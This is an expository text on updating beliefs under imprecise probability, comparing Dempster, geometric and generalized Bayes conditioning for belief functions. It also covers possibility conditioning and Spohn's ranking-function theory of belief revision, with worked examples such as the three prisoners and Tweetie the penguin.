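A belief function and the family of probabilities that fits it give the same bounds at first, but the bounds may differ after someone learns that B is true. This is because probability has one standard rule for learning a fact, strict conditionalization, while belief functions have several. At least three of these agree with strict conditionalization when the belief function is an ordinary probability function, but they often disagree with each other otherwise.

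### Three rules

The disagreement is about focal sets that lie partly inside B and partly outside it. Ellsberg's urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow, so the belief function assigns mass 1/3 to {red} and 2/3 to {black, yellow}. If someone draws a ball and reports only that it is not yellow, then B is {red, black}, and the question is what should happen to the 2/3.

Dempster conditioning moves all of it to {black}. Every focal set shrinks to the part of it that lies inside B, and sets with no such part drop out. Dividing the remaining masses by Pl(B) makes them sum to 1 again. The result is

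Bel(A | B) = (Bel(A or not-B) − Bel(not-B)) / (1 − Bel(not-B))

Pl(A | B) = Pl(A and B) / Pl(B)

This is the special case of Dempster's rule for combining two sources when one source is certain of B. Kerkvliet and Meester reject the general rule but justify this case separately. They read m(C) as the probability that what we know is exactly C, and condition that probability in the usual way on our knowledge being consistent with B.

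The geometric rule, which Suppes and Zanotti proposed in 1977, keeps only the focal sets that lie wholly inside B:

Bel(A | B) = Bel(A and B) / Bel(B)

The generalized Bayes rule goes back to the family of probabilities. It conditions each of them on B and takes the smallest and largest results. Nobody has to search the whole family to apply it, because Fagin and Halpern (2013), in *A New Approach to Updating Beliefs*, a paper that first appeared in 1991, give a formula:

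Bel(A | B) = Bel(A and B) / (Bel(A and B) + Pl(not-A and B))

Pl(A | B) = Pl(A and B) / (Pl(A and B) + Bel(not-A and B))

They found that others had already published essentially the same formula, including Dempster in 1967. Their own main result is that the new bounds form a belief function whenever Bel(B) is above 0.

After the report "not yellow", the three rules give these values:

| | Red | Black |
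|---|---|---|
| Before the report | 1/3 | 0 to 2/3 |
| Dempster conditioning | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Generalized Bayes rule | 1/3 to 1 | 0 to 2/3 |
| Geometric rule | 1 | 0 |

If the urn holds k black balls, the correct probability of red is now 30/(30 + k). Dempster conditioning gives this value if all 60 of the other balls are black, and the geometric rule gives it if none are. The generalized Bayes rule covers every case in between and is clearly the best of the three for the urn.

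Kerkvliet and Meester reach the opposite conclusion about an example with the same structure. The suspects in a crime are a father, a mother and their son. Evidence with a weight of 0.9 points to the parents without distinguishing between them, and evidence with a weight of 0.1 points to the son. If we suppose that the culprit is a man, Dempster conditioning gives the father's guilt a belief of 0.9, while the generalized Bayes rule gives it a range from 0 to 0.9. Kerkvliet and Meester find 0.9 more appropriate.

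Whether 0.9 is a reasonable degree of belief in the father's guilt depends on what the number measures. If it is the chance that a coded message means "one of the parents did it", a message with that meaning now points to the father, and 0.9 is reasonable. If it is the proportion of similar crimes that a parent committed, most of the guilty parents may have been mothers, and nothing supports a belief of 0.9 in the father's guilt.

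All three rules agree if no focal set lies partly inside B and partly outside it. B then already has a precise probability, and we only need to rescale.

### The three prisoners

A governor has chosen one of three prisoners, Art, Bob and Carl, at random for a pardon. The other two will die. Art asks a guard, who knows the outcome, to name one person other than Art who will die. Art argues that the answer cannot tell him anything about his own chances, since at least one of Bob and Carl will die anyway. The guard truthfully answers "Bob". Art now feels better, because with only him and Carl left, his chance of a pardon seems to have risen from 1/3 to 1/2.

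The frame has four worlds, because the guard has a choice only if the pardon is Art's. The belief function has three focal sets, each with mass 1/3:

- Art gets the pardon, and the guard says "Bob" or "Carl".
- Bob gets the pardon, and the guard says "Carl".
- Carl gets the pardon, and the guard says "Bob".

If the guard says "Bob", Dempster conditioning removes the focal set for Bob's pardon and shrinks Art's focal set to the world in which the guard says "Bob". This leaves two masses of 1/3, and rescaling makes each 1/2. The geometric rule keeps only Carl's focal set, because Art's focal set is partly outside "the guard says Bob". Carl's pardon becomes certain and Art's chance of a pardon falls to 0.

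The generalized Bayes rule requires us to consider the guard's habits. Let d be the probability that the guard says "Bob" if the pardon is Art's. The probability that the pardon is Art's and the guard says "Bob" is d/3, and the probability that it is Carl's and the guard says "Bob" is 1/3. So

P(Art's pardon | "Bob") = (d/3) / (d/3 + 1/3) = d / (1 + d)

As d goes from 0 to 1, this goes from 0 to 1/2. If the guard says "Carl", the formula is the same with 1 − d in place of d, so the interval is again 0 to 1/2. Dempster conditioning and the geometric rule also each give the same values whichever name the guard says.

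| | Art's chance at first | After "Bob" | After "Carl" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster conditioning | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Generalized Bayes rule | 1/3 | 0 to 1/2 | 0 to 1/2 |
| Geometric rule | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Bayes, guard with d = 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Bayes, guard with d = 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 0 |

Gong and Meng (2017), in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating*, call Dempster conditioning the optimist's answer and the geometric rule the pessimist's. After "Bob", the optimist in effect assumes that the guard says "Bob" whenever possible, and after "Carl", that he says "Carl" whenever possible. Either assumption might be true, but they cannot both be, and the pessimist makes the same mistake in reverse. More generally, Fagin and Halpern show that Dempster conditioning gives the bounds that would be correct if the process that picks a world from each focal set always picked one inside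 B when it could, an assumption they call somewhat unnatural.

Pearl complains that the gap between belief and plausibility has vanished. Art knows nothing about the guard's habits, yet his belief and plausibility are both 1/2, as if he had precise information.

In *Rejoinder to Comments on "Reasoning With Belief Functions"*, Pearl reports that Smets thought the answer 1/2 perfectly reasonable, and that Dubois and Prade defended it by arguing that three equally likely possibilities have become two. Pearl answers that the two are no longer equally likely, because the guard could have named Carl but didn't, and would never have named Art. Pearl is right if the guard sometimes names Carl when free to choose.

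### Dilation and sure loss

Under the generalized Bayes rule, Art's chance goes from exactly 1/3 to somewhere between 0 and 1/2, whichever name he hears. This widening is called dilation, and it means Art can predict that the answer will make his opinion vaguer.

Gong and Meng take another example from the statistician Andrew Gelman. The world's greatest boxer fights the world's greatest wrestler, and someone tosses a fair coin. We know nothing about who will win. A witness then tells us that either the coin landed heads and the boxer won, or it landed tails and the wrestler won. The generalized Bayes rule now allows heads any probability from 0 to 1, and it would do the same if the witness had reported the opposite pairing. *Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing* (2021) describes a similar case with two coins, and comments that a jump from 1/2 to the whole interval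 makes the earlier opinion seem too precise, the later one too imprecise, or both.

But the jump has a good explanation. Suppose the fight and the toss are independent and the boxer wins with probability r. Given the witness's report, the probability of heads is

(r/2) / (r/2 + (1 − r)/2) = r

The report links the coin to the fight, so anyone who knows nothing about the fight now knows nothing about the coin either. If the witness had reported the opposite pairing, the probability of heads would be 1 − r instead of r. These two probabilities average to 1/2 for every value of r. The intervals don't show this because they describe each possible report separately. Similarly, Art's chance can be 1/2 after the guard says "Bob" or 1/2 after the guard says "Carl", but not both for the same guard.

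Dempster conditioning leaves the coin at 1/2 and gives the boxer a chance of exactly 1/2 whichever report the witness makes, although we knew nothing about the boxer before. Gong and Meng call this contraction and find it no less troubling than dilation, because if we are bound to end up with the narrower interval, we might as well adopt it before hearing the report. They do find that one reading of the report supports Dempster conditioning. If the witness means that the coin decides the fight, then the boxer's chance really is 1/2. This is new knowledge about how the world works, and updating on it is called revision. If the two results merely happened to match, we learn about only one occasion. Updating on that is called focusing, and the generalized Bayes answer makes more sense for it.

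Sure loss, a different failure, occurs when every possible answer moves the whole interval in the same direction, so that it no longer overlaps the old one. Suppose a spectator knows what Art knows and uses Dempster conditioning. Before the guard speaks, the spectator will sell for 0.40 a bet that pays 1 if Art gets the pardon, because the bet seems worth only 1/3. After the guard speaks, the spectator will buy it back for 0.45, because it seems worth 1/2. The spectator loses 0.05 whatever the guard says and whoever gets the pardon. With the geometric rule, the spectator would buy the bet for 0.30 and later sell it for 0.05, losing 0.25.

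Someone who uses the generalized Bayes rule avoids this. After hearing the answer, they will pay nothing for the bet and will not sell it for less than 1/2, so they make no second trade at a loss. According to Gong and Meng, people who treat the bounds as prices should therefore reject sure loss and need not worry much about dilation, which only makes them decline some bets. For people who treat the bounds as an estimate of an unknown probability, dilation is more troubling than sure loss, because they hoped that information would narrow the interval.

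### The sandwich principle

Shafer does not think that degrees of belief have to be betting prices, so he can dismiss the spectator's losses. Pearl has an objection that does not mention bets. Suppose we would have one degree of belief in A if we assumed B, and another if we assumed not-B. Pearl holds that our present degree of belief in A should lie somewhere between the two. He calls this the sandwich principle, and for belief functions he requires only one side of it:

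Bel(A) ≥ the smaller of Bel(A | B) and Bel(A | not-B)

Dempster conditioning breaks this rule in the prisoners' case. Art's belief in his pardon is 1/3, but it would be 1/2 whether the guard named Bob or Carl, the only two possible answers. He could raise it to 1/2 just by imagining the two answers, without asking the guard. Pearl connects the rule with the sure-thing principle for choices, and warns that people who violate it will spend resources on useless information.

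Art's belief rises only because the mass for Bob's pardon is removed and the remaining mass is rescaled, but Pearl's story of Peter, Paul and Mary shows that rescaling is not the only cause of the problem. Mary has made a sandwich and promises Paul $1,000 if Peter correctly guesses whether it is ham or turkey. Peter has no idea, so he tosses a fair coin to decide what to say.

The focal sets are "Peter says ham" and "Peter says turkey", each with mass 1/2, and each leaves the filling open. Neither lies inside "Peter is right", so Paul's belief that he will win is 0. Suppose Paul learns that the sandwich is ham. The first focal set shrinks to a world in which Peter is right, and the second to a world in which he is wrong. No mass disappears, so the masses need no rescaling. Paul's belief that he will win is now 1/2, and it would also be 1/2 if he learned that the sandwich was turkey.

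According to Pearl, this happens because belief means the probability that a claim can be proved. Peter's guess alone never proves that he is right, but if we add either filling as a premise, one of his two possible guesses does.

Kerkvliet and Meester defend the 0 in an abstract version of the same example. They argue that a belief of 0 that the two outcomes agree is correct, because we do not know what produces the second outcome and it may always be the opposite of the first. They also prove that the overall belief is a weighted average of the conditional beliefs whenever every focal set lies inside one of the possible answers. Learning how the coin landed meets this condition. Paul's belief that he will win is then 0 after either heads or tails, which fits his initial 0.

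Their defence works if we know nothing about how the two outcomes are connected. But Mary made her sandwich before Peter tossed the coin, so the sandwich cannot always be the opposite of what he says. The coin and the sandwich count as independent under Kerkvliet and Meester's definition, which requires the masses to multiply, so their kind of independence is evidently too weak to express what Paul knows.

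The generalized Bayes rule does not give Paul's answer either if we start from this belief function. It puts his chance of winning anywhere from 0 to 1, both before and after he learns the filling. The rule needs a slight extension here, because "ham" has a belief of 0. If we instead keep only the probability functions in which the fair coin is independent of the sandwich, each gives Paul a chance of 1/2 before and after. But no belief function can represent this family, which has the same structure as Pearl's example of a fair coin and an independent coin of unknown bias.

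### Protocols for new information

Shafer replies that conditioning is strictly legitimate only if we have a protocol, which specifies what we might learn and under what conditions. In a game of chance, the order of play supplies this protocol. The players see each result as it occurs, and nobody chooses which facts to tell them.

Shafer points out that Art can go wrong using ordinary probability theory alone. If Art gives each prisoner a probability of 1/3, he gets 1/2 when he conditions on "Bob will die", and he would also get 1/2 from "Carl will die". His mistake is to condition on what the guard said instead of on the guard's saying it. To correct it, he needs a probability for each answer the guard might give. If Art has no evidence about the guard's habits, Shafer thinks Art cannot construct a good Bayesian argument.

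The puzzle is therefore not peculiar to belief functions, but that does not justify Dempster conditioning. The belief function above already includes the guard's answers, and the rule still raises Art's chance to 1/2. Shafer agrees that the rule is illegitimate here and gives two reasons. First, the guard's information is biased, because the guard never names Art. Second, the chances of 1/3 concern the pardon itself, so their connection with the question is permanent, whereas the connection between Betty's reliability and the fallen tree was temporary.

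Pearl finds the distinction between permanent and temporary connections hard to define and to test. He asks what would happen if the values of 1/3 came from three pieces of evidence, one about each prisoner, instead of a random choice. If the connection then counted as temporary, Dempster conditioning would be allowed and would give the same strange result. Shafer's point about bias still holds, because the guard still never names Art. But it requires users of belief functions to consider how a source selects what to say, and Art could not answer that sort of question.

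To strengthen the point, Pearl imagines that Art separately asks a thousand guards, none of whom knows about the others, and they all say "Bob". This surely suggests that the guards could not say "Carl" because Carl has the pardon. If each guard who is free to choose tosses a fair coin, even ten answers of "Bob" reduce Art's chance of a pardon to 1/1,025. Dempster conditioning leaves it at 1/2 no matter how many guards he asks.

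The example is also awkward for the generalized Bayes rule. If n guards choose independently and each says "Bob" with probability d when free to choose, Art's chance is dⁿ / (1 + dⁿ). This still ranges from 0 to 1/2, because d might be 1. The interval shrinks only if Art can rule out guards who always say "Bob". If he is sure that d is at most 0.9, for example, ten answers reduce the upper bound to about 0.26 and fifty reduce it to about 0.005. So Pearl is right that Art needs some assumption about the guards, but a rough upper bound on d is enough.

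Shafer also doubts the sandwich principle. He thinks it is attractive only if we know that we will learn either B or not-B. When the new information comes from a longer and more varied list of possibilities, what we would have believed given not-B matters less. This restriction is reasonable, but both of Pearl's examples meet Shafer's condition, since the guard must say "Bob" or "Carl" and the sandwich must be ham or turkey.

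Shafer's other reply is that families of probabilities break the principle too. This is true of the two-sided version. Art's lower probability is 1/3 at first and 0 after either answer, and 1/3 does not lie between 0 and 0. But Pearl's inequality asks only that 1/3 be at least as large as the smaller of 0 and 0, which it is. Fagin and Halpern prove that the generalized Bayes rule always satisfies it:

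1. Suppose the new lower bound for A is at least x, whether we learn B or not-B.
2. Then every probability function in the family gives A at least x conditional on B, and at least x conditional on not-B.
3. In each function, the probability of A is a weighted average of these two values, so it is also at least x.
4. The smallest probability of A in the family is therefore at least x.

The same reasoning shows that the old upper bound is never above the larger of the two new ones. Pearl notes that we can then always pick values from the three intervals that satisfy the full sandwich principle. In Art's case we can pick 1/3 each time, which corresponds to a guard who tosses a fair coin. Under Dempster conditioning his three values are exactly 1/3, 1/2 and 1/2, so no such choice is possible. Shafer's reply therefore puts the two approaches on the same level only if we ignore the weaker version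 of the principle, the version Pearl used against belief functions.

### Does the order of learning matter?

With ordinary probabilities, we get the same result whether we learn B and then C, C and then B, or both at once. Dempster conditioning also has this property. Pearl objects that the generalized Bayes rule lacks it.

An urn holds 120 balls: 30 are red, 30 are white, 30 are either black or white in unknown proportion, and 30 are either yellow or white in unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball and tells us that it is neither white nor yellow. It must be red or black, and there are at most 30 black balls, so the probability of red is at least 1/2. Now suppose we learn these two facts separately, and after the first we keep only the new belief function.

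| What we learn | Lower bound for red |
|---|---|
| "Not white" and "not yellow" together | 0.50 |
| "Not white", then "not yellow" | 0.40 |
| "Not yellow", then "not white" | 0.43 |

After "not white", for example, red has a lower bound of 1/3 and black has an upper bound of 1/2. When we learn "not yellow", the formula gives red a new lower bound of (1/3) / (1/3 + 1/2) = 0.40. But red is at 1/3 only if there are 30 yellow balls, and black is at 1/2 only if there are none. The formula combines these two incompatible cases because it uses only the bounds, which don't include the information that the cases exclude each other.

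Shafer explains that the problem arises only if we keep the bounds and discard the family. If we condition every possible composition of the urn on "not white", keep the results, and condition those on "not yellow", the lower bound is 0.50 in either order. He also questions whether order should be irrelevant, since a protocol fixes the order in which we can learn things. That may justify the difference between 0.40 and 0.43, but not the difference between either of them and 0.50, because even with a fixed order we lose information that we had at the start. Fagin and Halpern conclude that a belief function is easier to compute with than a family, but that using one can lose information.

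### Contradictions between the rules, and starting from ignorance

Gong and Meng prove that the interval from the generalized Bayes rule always contains the intervals from the other two rules, whenever those exist. They also prove that the generalized Bayes rule can never lead to sure loss or contraction. But if learning the answer to a question dilates A under either of the other rules, it also dilates A under the generalized Bayes rule.

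Dempster conditioning and the geometric rule can contradict each other. For a question with two possible answers, if learning the answer dilates A under one rule, it must contract A under the other. Gong and Meng illustrate this with an invented poll before the 2016 American election, which asks people whether they will vote for Clinton or Trump and whether they are Democrats or Republicans. Some people skip one question or both. In one version 20% answer neither question, and in another 4% do. The rest divide equally among the eight other ways of filling in the form.

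| Share voting for Clinton | 20% answer neither | 4% answer neither |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning the party | 0.300 to 0.700 | 0.360 to 0.640 |
| Dempster conditioning | 0.286 to 0.714 | 0.375 to 0.625 |
| Geometric rule | 0.333 to 0.667 | 0.333 to 0.667 |
| Generalized Bayes rule | 0.167 to 0.833 | 0.231 to 0.769 |

The results are the same for Democrats and Republicans. With 20% silent, knowing a voter's party makes our opinion about the vote slightly vaguer under Dempster conditioning and more precise under the geometric rule. With 4% silent, the effects are reversed. The poll means the same thing in both cases, so a narrower interval under either rule is not a sign that the party was informative.

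Another theorem applies when someone starts with no information about A, so that Bel(A) is 0 and Pl(A) is 1. If they learn some B whose belief was above 0, both the generalized Bayes rule and the geometric rule leave these values unchanged. Bel(A and B) cannot exceed Bel(A), so belief in A stays at 0, and the same argument for not-A keeps Pl(A) at 1. This kind of failure to learn is usually called belief inertia, and *Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing* describes it, along with dilation, as a famous problem.

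Imagine a test that gives the right result with probability 0.9 whether or not the patient is ill, and a doctor who has no idea how common the illness is. If a proportion p of patients are ill, the probability of illness after a positive result is

0.9p / (0.9p + 0.1(1 − p))

Since p can be anything from 0 to 1, so can the result, even after a hundred positive tests. Dempster conditioning does let the doctor learn. If the chance that the test is right stays at 0.9, a positive result gives a belief of 0.9 that the patient is ill. This matches the Bayesian answer only if half of all patients are ill. If only 1% are ill, the correct probability is about 0.08.

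Gong and Meng remark that avoiding sure loss and being able to learn from complete ignorance both seem rather basic requirements, yet none of the three rules meets both. The generalized Bayes rule avoids sure loss but cannot learn from complete ignorance. But if the doctor knows only that the illness affects at least 1% of patients, the lower bound rises to 0.08 after one positive result, 0.45 after two and 0.88 after three, provided the tests err independently.

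## Learning a fact: conditioning possibilities and ranks

A possibility measure is a belief function with nested focal sets, so it can be updated by Dempster conditioning, which divides the possibility of each world consistent with what one has learned by the possibility of what one has learned. Division requires the ratios between degrees to be meaningful, but on the qualitative reading of possibility theory the degrees only put worlds in order. Possibility theory therefore has a separate rule for people who can supply only an order.

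### Two rules for possibilities

Suppose Anna has lost her keys. She gives possibility 1 to her coat, 0.4 to the kitchen, 0.3 to the car and 0.1 to the office. She then searches the coat and doesn't find them. The coat drops to 0, and another place has to rise to 1, because the keys must be somewhere. The min-based rule raises the most possible remaining place to 1 and leaves the others unchanged. The product-based rule, which is Dempster conditioning, divides all the remaining degrees by 0.4.

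| Place | Before the search | Min-based rule | Product-based rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coat | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Kitchen | 0.4 | 1 | 1 |
| Car | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.75 |
| Office | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.25 |

The two rules come from different equations for "A and B":

Π(A and B) = min(Π(A | B), Π(B))

Π(A and B) = Π(A | B) × Π(B)

The equation with min can have more than one solution. For the kitchen, any value from 0.4 to 1 satisfies it, and the rule takes the largest.

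The min-based rule only compares degrees. If Anna had written 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 instead of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, the rule would give 1, 0.5 and 0.2, which is the same order as before. The product-based rule would give the car 0.56 instead of 0.75. Anna can use the product-based rule only if she means that the car is three quarters as possible as the kitchen.

But the min-based rule strangely makes Anna more certain of the next place after each failed search than she was of the last one. Before the search, the necessity of "coat" was 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. Afterwards the necessity of "kitchen" is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, and if the kitchen is empty too, the necessity of "car" is 0.9. Under the product-based rule the necessity of "kitchen" is only 0.25, which seems right, since she barely preferred the kitchen to the car.

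The min-based rule can also make evidence work in one direction only. Suppose a homeowner assigns these possibilities:

| | Window broken | Window intact |
|---|---|---|
| Burglary | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| No burglary | 0.5 | 1 |

If the homeowner learns that there was a burglary, the possibility of a broken window rises from 0.5 to 1, and that of an intact one falls from 1 to 0.2. But if they learn that the window is broken, the possibility of a burglary stays at 0.3, whereas the product-based rule raises it to 0.6. Someone who can only rank the four cases cannot obtain this increase, because the order does not show how far 0.3 is below 0.5.

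The min-based rule is cheap to compute with, which is one reason people use it. Baaj and Marquis (2025), in *П-NeSy*, apply it in a system that reasons with rules about what a neural network has recognised in images. They work out the possibility of a conclusion q from a premise p with a counterpart of the law of total probability:

Π(q) = max(min(Π(q | p), Π(p)), min(Π(q | not-p), Π(not-p)))

For the broken window, this is max(min(1, 0.3), min(0.5, 1)) = 0.5. Each conditional possibility sets an upper limit on its term, and a whole inference takes about as much computation as multiplying a vector by a matrix.

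Shackle faced the same choice with potential surprise. According to Spohn, he took the surprise of "A and B" to be the larger of the surprise of A and the surprise of B given A. He considered something like addition, which Spohn uses, but thought the maximum simpler and less unrealistic.

### Conditional ranks and firmness

The conditional rank of B given A is a difference:

κ(B | A) = κ(A and B) − κ(A)

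Suppose someone knows that Tweetie is a bird and gives rank 0 to "flies, not a penguin", 1 to "flightless penguin", 2 to "flightless, not a penguin" and 4 to "flying penguin". The rank of "penguin" is 1, so the rank of "flies" given "penguin" is 4 − 1 = 3. This person thinks Tweetie is not a penguin, but also believes, with strength 3, that if it is one, it cannot fly. When we translate ranks into possibilities, subtraction becomes division, so conditional ranks match the product-based rule.

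If the person simply adopted their ranks conditional on "penguin", every other world would get rank infinity, and they could never change their mind. Spohn therefore has people accept information with a certain firmness, n. When someone learns A with firmness n, the new rank of a world w is

κ(w) − κ(A), if A is true in w

κ(w) − κ(not-A) + n, if A is false in w

The differences between ranks within A stay the same, as do the differences between ranks within not-A. Only the position of one group relative to the other changes. Suppose a keeper says that Tweetie is a penguin, and the person accepts this with firmness 1. Later the keeper admits confusing two birds, and the person accepts with firmness 1 that Tweetie is not a penguin.

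| World | At first | After "penguin" | After "not a penguin" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flies, not a penguin | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Flightless penguin | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Flightless, not a penguin | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Flying penguin | 4 | 3 | 4 |

After the keeper's first statement, the person believes that Tweetie is a flightless penguin. The correction restores all the original ranks, because the person had originally believed "not a penguin" with strength 1. Spohn proves that suitable evidence can always reverse such a change, provided the ranks involved are finite.

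A firmness of 0 makes the person give up an opinion without adopting the opposite one, which is called contraction. If they accept "penguin" with firmness 0, the four ranks become 0, 0, 2 and 3, and the person suspends judgement on whether Tweetie is a penguin.

### Revising beliefs more than once

Spohn developed ranks to solve a problem in the standard theory of belief revision, known as AGM after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. In AGM, a person has a set of beliefs and an ordering of how reluctant they are to give up each one. If new information contradicts their beliefs, they give up the ones they are less reluctant to lose. We can also describe this by ordering worlds by plausibility. The person comes to believe whatever is true in all the most plausible worlds that fit the information.

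AGM revision gives the person new beliefs but no new ordering, and they need one for the next revision. Huber gives the example of Sophia, who believes that Wednesday will be sunny, more firmly that Tuesday will be rainy, and most firmly that weather forecasts are always right. On Monday she hears a forecast of rain for both days, so she gives up her belief about Wednesday. Then Tuesday is sunny. Either she misheard the forecast or forecasts are not always right, but AGM does not determine which she should believe, because her ordering dates from before the forecast.

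With ranks, Sophia can keep revising her beliefs. In Huber's version, she accepts with firmness 13 that the forecast predicted rain, and later accepts with the same firmness that Tuesday is dry. She ends up trusting her hearing, no longer believes that forecasts are always right, and again expects sunshine on Wednesday.

Spohn first considered whether an ordering without numbers would be enough. One option, now called lexicographic revision, is to move every world that fits the information ahead of every world that does not. Another, natural revision, moves only the most plausible of the fitting worlds to the front. After "Tweetie is a penguin", they give these orders:

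| Place in the order | Lexicographic revision | Natural revision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Flightless penguin | Flightless penguin |
| 2 | Flying penguin | Flies, not a penguin |
| 3 | Flies, not a penguin | Flightless, not a penguin |
| 4 | Flightless, not a penguin | Flying penguin |

Now suppose the person sees Tweetie fly. Under lexicographic revision they conclude that Tweetie is a flying penguin, and under natural revision that it is not a penguin. Either conclusion could be sensible, depending on how good the evidence for "penguin" was. Spohn's rule makes the conclusion depend on the firmness n with which the person accepted "penguin". Accepting it with firmness n gives rank n to "flies, not a penguin" and rank 3 to "flying penguin". When they see Tweetie fly, they stop believing that it is a penguin if n is below 3, keep believing it if n is above 3, and suspend judgement if n is exactly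 3.

In 1997, Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl proposed additional rules for repeated revision. One is that learning A should not change the order of the worlds where A is true. But lexicographic and natural revision both satisfy all the rules, so the rules do not determine what to believe about Tweetie. Spohn's argument that an ordering is not enough therefore seems strong, at least for anyone who thinks the quality of old evidence should affect how we respond to new evidence.

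### Giving up what one was sure of

Conditioning cannot undo a probability of 1. Among ranks, only an infinite one is permanent, so a person can give up even a belief of strength 1,000 if they accept its denial with positive firmness. Huber adds that a ranking function can always avoid giving infinite ranks to propositions that could be true, whereas on some very large frames a probability function must give some such propositions probability 0.

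Karl Popper extended probability theory so that conditional probabilities exist even when the condition has probability 0. But conditioning then produces an ordinary probability function, which doesn't determine how to update if another proposition of probability 0 turns out to be true. William Harper pointed out this gap in 1976, and AGM has the same one. Spohn addresses it by combining ranks with probabilities.

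People who count a probability of 0.999 as belief avoid the problem, because ordinary conditioning can lower that probability, but they face the lottery paradox.

### The consistency argument

Why should anyone's degrees of disbelief obey the rules for ranks? Huber (2006), in *The Consistency Argument for Ranking Functions*, offers an argument modelled on the Dutch book argument, with contradictory beliefs in place of lost money:

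1. We can measure how firmly a person disbelieves a claim by Huber's count of independent, minimally reliable sources.
2. It is a defect to have beliefs that are inconsistent or that leave out some of their own consequences.
3. A person's beliefs, including their conditional beliefs, are free of this defect and will remain so whatever they learn, if and only if these measured degrees obey the ranking axioms and the person updates by the ranking rules. This is a theorem.
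4. So degrees of disbelief should obey the ranking axioms.

Violating the min rule can lead to contradictory conditional beliefs. Suppose someone gives rank 4 to "flying penguin" and rank 1 to "flightless penguin", but rank 0 to "penguin", although the min rule requires rank 1. Given that Tweetie is a penguin, they disbelieve both that it flies and that it does not. Nothing may seem wrong until they learn that Tweetie is a penguin, when their beliefs become contradictory.

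To illustrate the measurement, Huber imagines passers-by on Sunset Boulevard telling him that Sacramento is the capital of California. If he stops disbelieving the claim after exactly n of them have said so, his rank for it is n. Real passers-by differ in reliability and may have heard the claim from each other, so Huber treats the ideal sources as a theoretical construct. The count measures his disbelief only if each source reduces it by the same amount, which already assumes that disbelief comes in equal units.

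The premise about consistency and consequences is more controversial. Kyburg would reject it, as would an author who believes every sentence in their book but not that the book is free of mistakes. Huber replies that the argument is addressed to people who want only true beliefs, and as many as possible. If all of someone's beliefs are true, they are consistent, and adding their consequences only adds more truths. This is correct, but a person who expects a few of their beliefs to be false has a reason not to believe the conjunction of them all, since it would be one more false belief.

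There is also an accuracy argument for ranking functions. Branden Fitelson and David McCarthy had proposed a measure of accuracy that penalises mistaken comparisons of confidence, which favours probabilities and belief functions but excludes ranking functions. Raidl and Spohn, in *An Accuracy Argument in Favor of Ranking Theory*, use a measure that also rewards correct comparisons. As in the dispute about the Brier score, the result depends on what counts as accuracy.

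### Measuring ranks by giving up beliefs

Critics of ranking theory ask where the numbers come from, and how two people differ if they order all worlds in the same way but assign them different ranks. Spohn (2007), in *Measuring Ranks via the Complete Laws of Iterated Contraction*, answers that the two people can differ in what they still believe after giving up several beliefs in succession. He agrees that "vague feelings" would be a poor answer.

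A single contraction reveals only an order. If someone has to give up "A and B", they give up whichever of A and B they hold less firmly, or both if they hold them equally firmly. Repeated contractions also reveal which of two gaps is larger. Suppose Ben is sure that his own keys are in his coat, and we want to know whether the gap between "car" and "kitchen" is larger or smaller than the gap between "gym" and "office". We ask him to give up three beliefs in turn:

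| Place | Rank at first | After giving up "neither kitchen nor car" | After giving up "neither office nor gym" | After giving up "neither car nor gym" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coat | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kitchen | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Car | 5 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Office | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Gym | 9 | 9 | 5 | 2 |

The first two contractions lower the ranks of the kitchen and the office to 0, so the ranks of the car and the gym now equal the two gaps, 3 and 5. In the last step Ben stops disbelieving "car" but still disbelieves "gym". This shows, without Ben having to state a number, that the gap between "gym" and "office" is the larger one.

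In *The Measurement of Ranks and the Laws of Iterated Contraction*, Hild and Spohn (2008) prove that enough comparisons of this kind determine all the ranks except for the choice of unit. They also give a complete set of laws for repeated contraction. Under one of these laws, the order in which a person gives up disbeliefs in two mutually exclusive claims makes no difference.

This answers the charge that the numbers are meaningless, but it does not show that people have them. The proof needs a rich frame, in which, for example, every proposition of finite rank has several mutually exclusive counterparts of the same rank. Tweetie's four worlds are too few. Each contraction that changes anything lowers at least one more world to rank 0, so there can be at most three such contractions in a row, and the person's answers cannot in general fix the ratios between the ranks. Spohn also admits that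 ranking theory has shaped his intuitions about the laws. Kern-Isberner, Bock and colleagues note that few papers have dealt with repeated contraction, so there is little independent work to check those intuitions against.

Ranking theory lets a person reserve the word "belief" for strengths above some threshold, and the choice of threshold also affects how they revise their beliefs. Raidl and Rott show in *Threshold-based belief change* that a threshold above 0 violates the AGM rule that information compatible with a person's beliefs should not make them lose any. Suppose belief requires a strength above 1. With the original ranks, "flightless, not a penguin" has rank 2, so the person believes that Tweetie is not a flightless non-penguin, but they have no opinion on whether Tweetie flies. If they now learn that it does not fly, the rank of "flightless, not a penguin" falls from 2 to 1, and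 they lose the belief.

### Whose firmness is it?

The firmness n in Spohn's rule is how strongly a person believes A after learning it, so it depends on their earlier beliefs as well as on the evidence. In 1991, Prakash Shenoy proposed a rule that uses a number z, which depends only on the evidence. The rule adds z to the rank of every world in not-A, then subtracts the same amount from every rank so that the lowest is 0 again.

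Suppose three people with different opinions hear the same keeper say that Tweetie is a penguin, and we set both n and z to 3. In the table, positive numbers are strengths of belief in "penguin" and negative numbers are strengths of disbelief.

| Before | Spohn's rule, n = 3 | Shenoy's rule, z = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 3 | −2 |
| −1 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 3 | 8 |

The value of n cannot come from the keeper's testimony alone, and the three people would need different values. If n measured the quality of the testimony, Spohn's rule would erase all their earlier differences of opinion, and the person who was already confident would become less so on hearing the keeper agree. That would be absurd, since Spohn accepts that a firmness lower than a person's previous strength of belief means they have received a reason against A.

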